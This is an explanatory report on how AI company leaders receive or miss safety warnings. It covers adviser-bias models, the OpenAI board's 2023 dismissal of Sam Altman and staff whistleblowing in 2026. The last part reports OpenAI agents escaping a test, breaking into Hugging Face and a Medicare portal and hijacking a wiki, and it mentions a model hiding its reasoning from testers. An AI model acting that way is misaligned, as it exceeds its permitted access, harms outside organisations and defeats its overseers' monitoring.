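An adviser may also distort her advice when she mainly wants the leader to act. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) considered an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a leader who can also reject them all. She agrees with him about the projects but ignores what he gains by rejecting them all. For example, a safety researcher might believe that a slow, expensive safeguard would work best but know that the leader is likely to refuse it and adopt nothing, so she recommends a cheap filter that looks better to him. Che and colleagues showed that advisers will sometimes recommend the project that looks better to the leader even when both sides would be better off with another. The leader then never hears the case for the better safeguard, and he has no reason to suspect an adviser who shares his goals.

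### Eight advisers who count as one and a half

Asking several advisers can protect a leader against one adviser's mistakes, provided they don't all make the same one. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) analysed experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. If eight advisers have all read the same evaluation report, a flaw in it affects all eight opinions.

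The correlation between two advisers' errors measures how far they go wrong together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose 60% of the variance in each adviser's error comes from something that all eight share, such as the report, and the remaining 40% is the adviser's own. The correlation is then 0.6. For *n* advisers whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent advisers is

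n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which for eight advisers and a correlation of 0.6 gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5.

Suppose each adviser's estimate of a risk is typically off by ten percentage points. The average of eight estimates would typically be off by about 3.5 points if the advisers' errors were independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would be off by about 8 points, only two points better than a single adviser's estimate.

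| Correlation of errors | Two advisers count as | Eight advisers count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, any number of those advisers is worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. They gave special attention to normally distributed (bell-curve) errors as a reasonable approximation in practice.

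The formula assumes that the advisers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the leader averages their estimates. The 0.6 is an illustration, and a company could estimate the true figure only by keeping records of its advisers' past forecasts. The formula also covers only random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. If all eight advisers are too optimistic because they own shares in the company, averaging their estimates doesn't reduce that bias.

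A leader can easily give too much weight to agreement among advisers. Eight people who tell him that a system is safe may have formed their opinions from the same briefing or from one another. Choosing eminent advisers doesn't solve this. Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed in 2018, had several retired statesmen and military officers on its board. The leader learns more by asking each adviser where their information comes from, and by replacing one who relied on the shared briefing with someone who has run a different test.

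### When a biased adviser is worth consulting

The political scientist Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational leader can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one, even when the adviser shares the leader's inclination. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

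Suppose again that 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerous. The leader leans towards release and will stop a system only if he thinks it is more likely than not to be dangerous. He can consult one of two advisers, who will each say only "stop" or "go".

The neutral adviser says "stop" to 14 of the 20 dangerous systems and 16 of the 80 safe ones. When she says "stop", the chance that the system is dangerous is 14 in 30, or 47%. This is below the leader's threshold, so he releases the system whatever she says.

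The enthusiast needs much stronger evidence before he objects to a release. He says "stop" to only 8 of the dangerous systems and, on average, 1.6 of the safe ones. When he says "stop", there is an 83% chance that the system is dangerous, so the leader listens. In this example, the enthusiast prevents eight dangerous releases, while the neutral adviser prevents none.

The result reverses for a cautious leader who will release a system only if the chance of danger is below 10%. The neutral adviser's "go" lowers the leader's estimate of that chance to about 9%, so the leader releases the system. The enthusiast's "go" lowers it only to 13%, so the leader stops the release whatever the enthusiast says. Which adviser is useful therefore depends on how much risk the leader will accept, and Calvert's argument doesn't justify surrounding every leader with enthusiasts. If a mistaken release could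 cause a catastrophe, the leader should accept very little risk.

The example also assumes that advisers give only a recommendation. If the neutral adviser shared her evidence, the leader could apply his own threshold to it and would lose nothing by consulting her.

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) argued that advisers who disagree with the leader work harder, which is a different reason to choose them. In their model, the adviser must work to find evidence, which she can then disclose or withhold but not falsify. She and the leader would want the same decision if they both knew the truth, and they disagree only about what the truth is likely to be.

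An adviser who thinks a system is dangerous has an extra reason to test it if the leader thinks it is fairly safe, because she expects the evidence to prove her right and change his mind. A like-minded adviser lacks this reason because the leader already agrees with her. The adviser who disagrees is also more likely to hide a reassuring result. The leader knows this, so when she reports nothing, he suspects that she is hiding good news and becomes more confident in the system. She wants to avoid this, which gives her a second reason to look for solid evidence.

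Che and Kartik quantify the first motive by calculating how much an adviser gains from a finding that everyone can see. Suppose the finding is as uncertain as the leader's and adviser's opinions were beforehand, and set the variance of those opinions to 1. An adviser who shares the leader's opinion gains 0.5, all of it from knowing more. An adviser whose opinion differs from the leader's by one standard deviation gains the same 0.5, plus 0.75 from persuading him. Her total of 1.25 is two and a half times as large, so she is willing to put more effort into getting the finding.

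An adviser who disagrees with the leader makes this extra effort, but she also withholds some of what she finds. If her effort were fixed, he would do best with an adviser who agreed with him. But when she chooses how hard to look, a slight disagreement is always better for him than none, because she withholds almost nothing while her motive to persuade him is already large by comparison. This doesn't imply that more disagreement is always better. The result also applies whether the adviser is more optimistic or more pessimistic than the leader, so a leader who relies on a committed pessimist should expect to miss some good news.

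This motive comes from a disagreement about facts, and a difference in aims has a weaker effect. An investor who wants a faster release whatever the evidence doesn't expect testing to change the leader's mind in his favour, so he has less reason to pay for it. Che and Kartik found that a slight difference in aims may not help the leader at all on its own, but can help when combined with a difference of opinion. An investor who wants speed and expects the tests to support it will work harder to produce evidence than one who wants speed but doubts that they will.

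Che and Kartik also warned against leaving the decision to the adviser, because she would no longer need to persuade anyone. But in the cheap-talk example, the leader did better by handing over the decision. The results differ because the adviser in the cheap-talk example already has her information, while Che and Kartik's adviser has to find it. Che and Kartik's assumption seems more realistic for a new AI system that nobody has tested thoroughly, and it favours a board that keeps the power to decide.

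### Loyal advisers and informed ones

A leader may have to choose between an adviser who shares his aims and one who knows more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) found in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that consulting both can be a mistake. In their model, the leader and the advisers each receive one piece of evidence, pointing up or down, about a number between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example, an adviser tells the truth only if a lie would move the leader too far.

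With one well-informed adviser, each report changes the leader's estimate by 0.25, and the adviser is truthful as long as his bias is no more than 0.125. If the leader adds a loyal adviser who is almost as well informed, each report changes the estimate by only about 0.2, and the limit on the first adviser's bias falls to about 0.1. An informed adviser with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be truthful alone but not alongside the loyal one, so the leader does better to dismiss the loyal adviser. If the informed adviser's bias is above 0.125, he is not truthful even alone, and the leader has to rely on the loyal one.

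The evidence that leaders favour loyalty comes from politics. Migrow and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Parsneau, which found that American presidents put loyalty above experience when they nominated officials just below cabinet level to high-priority departments. They also cite Krause and O'Connell (2019), who found that loyalty tends to crowd out expertise in top appointments. These studies fit the model, but a president might also prefer loyal people because they will carry out his policies, regardless of the advice they give him.

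All of these models except Prendergast's focus on a leader who wants to know the truth. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) drops that assumption. In its model, people's hopes and fears about the future affect how they feel now, so they may interpret or remember bad news in ways that make it easier to bear. A chief executive who has promised investors a spring release might choose optimistic advisers for this reason. Even if they tell him what they believe, he will hear few warnings.

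## What did OpenAI's board know before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

A chief executive who wants good news can choose optimistic advisers, but the directors who oversee him rely on him for much of what they know about the company. OpenAI's directors came to distrust what Sam Altman told them. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed him and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them.

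A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its board's job was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. Four of the board's six members removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held the other two seats. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then called for Altman's return. He was back within days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

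The episode is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly betraying its nonprofit purpose. At the trial in April and May 2026, the jury heard former directors and executives testify under oath, several of them in recorded depositions. Other evidence comes from interviews, chiefly one that Toner gave in May 2024, and from journalists who relied on insiders. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote the most detailed account, in an article and a book published in 2025. Sworn testimony deserves more weight because witnesses who lie risk prosecution, but some of these witnesses were repeating what others had told them.

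### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in her 2024 interview, covered by Fox Business in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. She later testified that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him.

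Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But Toner had made the same complaint two years before the trial, and McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to tell the directors contributed to his dismissal.

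Two of the directors who took over after the dismissal, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, answered Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable argument that the launch added little danger, but it doesn't really explain why nobody told the directors in advance, when they could still have asked questions about it.

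### The safety reviews

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed risky releases, was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so even a completed review did not guarantee that a release was safe.

In her 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of repeatedly giving the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it virtually impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. She didn't list the occasions. Testimony at the trial and Hagey's reporting describe three incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board:

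| Release | What Altman allegedly did | Whom it misled | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Said the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three | The directors | McCauley |
| A version of GPT-4 that Microsoft released in India | Did not disclose that Microsoft had skipped the review | The directors | Campbell on the release, McCauley on the non-disclosure |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a later model | Said OpenAI's lawyers considered a review unnecessary | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer | Murati, and McCauley from screenshots |

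Press reports often treat India and GPT-4 Turbo as a single incident. For example, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports McCauley as testifying that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". In the deposition, quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer asked McCauley about India and GPT-4 Turbo in separate questions, and she answered yes to both. The merged version wrongly suggests that Altman misreported legal advice to get a model into India.

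McCauley mostly just agreed with the lawyer's descriptions, so her answers are good evidence that these incidents mattered to her when she voted, but they add little detail about what happened.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, the directors received a false report about safety in response to their own oversight, which is more serious than an omission. They had no reason to look into the other two enhancements because they believed both had been approved.

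The India release is better established. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported her concern that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

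Even if the model was harmless, the directors needed to know that Microsoft had released it in India without the review that both companies had agreed to. They would presumably have asked how that could happen, and whether it could happen again with a more dangerous model.

### What Murati was told about GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo began inside management. In testimony that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model had to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

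Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports her testimony that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", which she called a "misalignment" between the two men. Hagey also reported that OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

This is strong evidence that Altman gave Murati an inaccurate account of the legal advice, but weaker evidence that he lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon or remembered a looser conversation. Murati plainly didn't believe either explanation, and she knew both men well.

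It's also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it didn't, and asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume so. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was paid $1,500 an hour and had no knowledge of what OpenAI had done. Sutskever, who wrote about the incident for the directors in 2023, testified that he didn't know whether the review took place.

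A false claim that the lawyers have waived a review can do more damage than a softened test result, because a skipped review leaves no findings to discover later. Murati noticed the discrepancy because she could ask Kwon directly, but the directors seldom had a chance to check claims that way.

### How the directors found things out

Toner said in 2024 that a board can't function if it distrusts the chief executive, because he is its "main conduit to the company". OpenAI's directors had few other regular sources and learned several important facts by accident or in private.

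At a dinner, founders and investors asked D'Angelo about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. According to Toner's deposition, he emailed the other directors to find out how it worked, and in the exchange that followed they learned that Altman owned it. Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *OpenAI #12*, by thezvi, a commentator who strongly criticises Altman, says Hagey's article includes Altman's explanation that the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. The discovery concerned finances rather than safety, but it affected how far the directors trusted Altman on everything else.

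Each discovery also looked minor at the time. Toner told the interviewer that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), and it took the directors years to see a pattern. An unannounced launch or a missed review can be an honest oversight, so directors who consider each incident separately may excuse all of them. Once directors have lost trust, they may also see dishonesty in ordinary mistakes.

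Senior colleagues had more to tell the board, but did so late. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner said that in autumn 2023 two executives "suddenly" began to describe experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". They sent screenshots and said there was no point in giving Altman feedback, a belief that keeps many employees silent. Toner added that the two had since tried to play down what they told the board.

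Sutskever could reach the board more easily than most because he was a director himself. But Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened through several departures in 2023. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and sent it only to them, as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

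Hagey also reports that after Murati criticised Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. If true, this was an attempt to stop information from reaching the board informally, and not just to discourage complaints. It is less certain than the India release. Sutskever's memo listed the same meetings under "subtle retaliation", but he hadn't spoken to the head of human resources about them.

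### Several accounts from one source

Sutskever testified that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. The section on GPT-4 Turbo relied entirely on her material. The memo ran to dozens of pages and came from a co-founder, but it may have given the directors less independent support for their suspicions than it seemed to. McCauley's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo also drew on screenshots. A journalist's account of the same incident, which Windows Central repeated, described a screenshot reportedly from Murati's messages.

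Three accounts of what Altman said to Murati may all have come from her. She had firsthand knowledge and supplied documents, so the directors had good reason to take her seriously, but they shouldn't have counted Sutskever's agreement as independent confirmation.

Sutskever said that he hadn't spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to some of the other people he named. In his memo, he suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

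The directors protected the people who had spoken to them in confidence, which meant not testing the evidence properly. If they had questioned a dozen managers, someone would probably have told Altman, and their sources might have suffered for it.

It also left the board members unable to explain their decision. Murati became interim chief executive and pressed them for a fuller justification. Hagey reported that they hadn't told even Murati why they had dismissed Altman, partly because they wanted to hide that she was a source. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and wasn't transparent. She wanted Altman back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

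More than 95% of employees, including senior leaders, signed a letter asking for Altman's reinstatement, but not necessarily because they trusted him. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" without Altman. Many employees also owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving.

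### Who was allowed to oversee him

Altman also had some influence over who sat on the board. Before the dismissal, the directors considered several AI safety specialists as new members, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed significantly to a deadlock. As best she could recall, he generally proposed people with more commercial start-up experience.

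In April 2023 he emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought D'Angelo clearly met the standard the board had agreed, because his company sold access to other firms' language models but didn't train its own. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had started to oversee the company more actively.

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. McCauley testified that Altman then falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. According to Hagey, he made this claim to Sutskever. The attempt to remove Toner failed once the directors compared accounts, and it did more to destroy their trust in Altman than any single safety review.

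If Altman had succeeded in removing both directors, the board would have lost two of the people most likely to question what he told them. Some of his reasons may have been innocent. A fast-growing company needs directors who understand business, and Toner's paper bothered other people too. Sutskever testified that he found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported her removal.

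### The replies

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my ..." Both answers are about his character in general, and the Axios account includes no specific reply from him about India or GPT-4 Turbo.

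Murati's evidence is also less damning about safety than many headlines implied. She said her concern was about management, and described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said that he undermined her, avoided controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. She didn't call GPT-4 Turbo dangerous, and she wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

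OpenAI's main reply relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers oversaw as a committee of the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

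Responding to Toner's interview two months later, Taylor said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He said the review had concluded that the directors did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. In their column in *The Economist*, he and Summers rejected the claims that Toner and McCauley had made in the same magazine when arguing that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had ruled out any safety concern that made it necessary to replace Altman.

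The review's stated conclusion and Toner's account conflict less than this exchange suggests. Toner has also denied that a technical advance frightened the board. She says the directors could no longer believe Altman, partly because of what he had told them about safety processes. A board can lose trust in a chief executive for that reason without thinking any product is dangerous. WilmerHale's conclusion about the directors' motive therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misinformed them about the GPT-4 enhancements or India.

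Critics have also questioned the review. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned article, reports that six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency, and that the lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally without writing a report. If these anonymous, second-hand claims are correct, later directors have only the review's conclusion and no record of the evidence to check it against.

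McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. She recalled that Taylor had brought up his long connection with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him as a possible director earlier in 2023. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

The trial didn't resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, and even a decision on that question would not have required a ruling on every statement Altman made to his directors.

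### What the board changed

When Altman returned in November 2023, Taylor became chair of the board, Summers joined it, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In March 2024 the board added three directors from outside the company, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and reinstated Altman as a director.

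The board also announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gave staff a formal way to raise the kind of complaint that Murati and Sutskever had taken to directors privately. Two months later the board formed its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, one of the specialists the old board had considered, has since joined it.

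## What happens to warnings from AI company staff, and what protects those who give them?

About two years after OpenAI's new board set up an anonymous hotline, two employees emailed a warning directly to top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a *New York Times* report from September 2026. The employees said no extra security measures followed. In July 2026, some months after the emails, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

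On this account, OpenAI's executives received the two employees' warning unfiltered, read it and gave a reason for overruling it, contrary to the headline's accusation that the company ignored the employees.

The reporters don't name the executives who replied, or say whether Altman or any director saw the emails. Employees told them that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. They also said Altman wasn't closely involved, according to the full text in DT Next. If the exchange ended with the executives who replied, they overruled the warning and kept it from the people above them, so Altman and the directors could truthfully say that they never rejected it.

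Outsiders also can't tell how unreasonable the decision looked at the time, because employees at a large company raise many concerns and reporters mostly hear about the ones that turned out to be right. The reporters in this case saw the messages, which is better than relying on memory, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

Some evidence suggests that better monitoring would have helped. In late October, OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face attack to its new monitors, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). However, the company presumably built these monitors knowing what had gone wrong, and a replay can't show whether anyone would have acted on the alarm.

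Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the *Times* that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said that it needed to move faster on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In these statements, he did not dispute what the executives wrote to the two employees. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives raised the emails with Altman on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group. The omission might be selective reporting, depending on what Casar had asked.

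Employees told the *Times* that colleagues had also raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. Patrick Wardle, an outside software analyst, had similar trouble. He said that his team reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official programme for such reports, where the report languished. It reached the right engineers only after he informally contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, all of whom were responsive.

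### An intrusion that took two months to find

Sometimes leaders lack a warning because nobody in the company has one to give. In one case, OpenAI's technology got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| June | Access to the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access | Some people at OpenAI |
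| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government | OpenAI and the government |

Between June and August, it was impossible for a manager to soften the news or for a whistleblower to report it. A better hotline wouldn't have helped, but the better monitoring that the two employees had asked for might have.

The delay after the discovery is different because somebody knew by then. It lasted between ten days and about six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Some delay is reasonable while engineers establish what an agent did. OpenAI hasn't said when in those weeks Altman or the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the intrusion, so the dates can't show whether the news also moved slowly inside the company.

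OpenAI took longer to disclose another case, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers had made it public, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

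### Group chats, dinners and an open letter

Employees also took their worries to one another. After the Hugging Face attack, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. Employees talked in office message channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times* and based on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies. Some joked that they had lost count of their group chats and the open letters they had signed.

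More than a thousand staff from the top AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. They called for companies to slow the most advanced work so that safety could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A colleague responded in a staff chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Researchers at several companies then went public with their own fears. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked workers thinking of leaving to consider what leverage they had if they stayed.

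Six people told the *Times* that some employees took the opportunity to urge top executives to pause development. That week, Altman told staff at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

The staff may have influenced both men, but it's hard to say how much, because both had already written about severe risks from AI and members of Congress were calling for investigations at the same time. The two men also had reasons to hesitate that the letter-writers didn't have to weigh. Both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, and people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that an agreement to slow down together might break competition law.

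### "Out of touch"

By November employees were complaining about their leaders again. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

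An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back even when that costs it money. For example, the spokesperson said, it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. Both companies described what they were doing about the risks, which doesn't really answer the charge that their executives misjudge those risks.

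"Out of touch" could mean that the executives haven't heard about the results that frighten their researchers, or that they have heard and are less frightened. They evidently know the general argument, since Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. But a chief executive can agree that AI is dangerous and still not know that, say, a particular model has been hiding its reasoning from its testers. Mills's sources are anonymous, and her report doesn't give the number who complained, so we can't tell from it which meaning is right.

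David Robinson made a different complaint under his own name. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, and published an essay in *The Atlantic* when he left. People Matters quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks it should. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of safeguards, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

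Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a change in the company's thinking, but said the pace of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. A team that has to go straight from one launch to the next may never have a free week to write down what worried its members about the last one, so warnings can be lost without anyone suppressing them. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both by then, but only after its agents had attacked other organisations.

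### Do staff networks tell leaders anything new?

An open letter with a thousand signatures represents far fewer than a thousand independent opinions, because many of the signatories read the same incident reports and belong to the same group chats. A leader who reads it may still feel that he has heard from a thousand advisers. By the formula for overlapping advisers, if the signatories' errors had a correlation of only 0.2, a thousand of them would count as about five independent advisers.

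The employees who signed the letter also chose to do so. Those who think their colleagues exaggerate the danger are unlikely to join a chat about it, and they have published no comparable letter. So the leader can't infer from the letter what his staff as a whole believe.

The biggest limitation of the networks is probably that confidentiality rules restrict what staff can share. Staff at different companies can tell each other that they are frightened, but not exactly which test result frightened them. By the time their worry reaches an open letter, it has become a general request to slow down, which Altman and Amodei had heard many times. The two OpenAI employees gave executives a much more useful warning, that particular tests lacked adequate monitoring.

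On the other hand, a letter goes straight to the chief executive, so no manager can reword it on the way. Networks can also make people less afraid to speak. A group chat lets employees who have each kept quiet about the same problem find one another. An employee who learns that forty colleagues share her concern has less reason to fear that they will call her a troublemaker. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and described the resignations and posts of September as "a bit of a dam break".

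No public account describes a specific safety finding that reached a leader through one of these networks after failing to reach him through managers. Without such a case, the networks seem mainly to gather people who already agree and to show leaders how strongly they feel. A chief executive can usefully learn from this that he may lose his best researchers, but he learns less about whether a given model is safe to release.

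### What speaking up has cost people

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stronger protection. These agreements were a serious obstacle to information because former employees, who know what happened and no longer fear for their jobs, are otherwise the people most free to talk.

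OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It told former employees it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from the promise unless it had made the same promise to them. Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the threat to cancel shares and should have. The news site Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI that power. He may have signed them without taking in the clause, in which case he was unaware of information he had been given.

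In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal.

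Fear of speaking out continued after the exit agreements ended. In October 2025 several of OpenAI's critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, revealed that the company had served them with legal demands for documents. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly and said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the demands a normal part of the company's legal dispute with Musk. Achiam was a senior manager discussing something that was already public. If he thought his career might be at risk, a junior researcher with an unwelcome test result would have more reason to worry.

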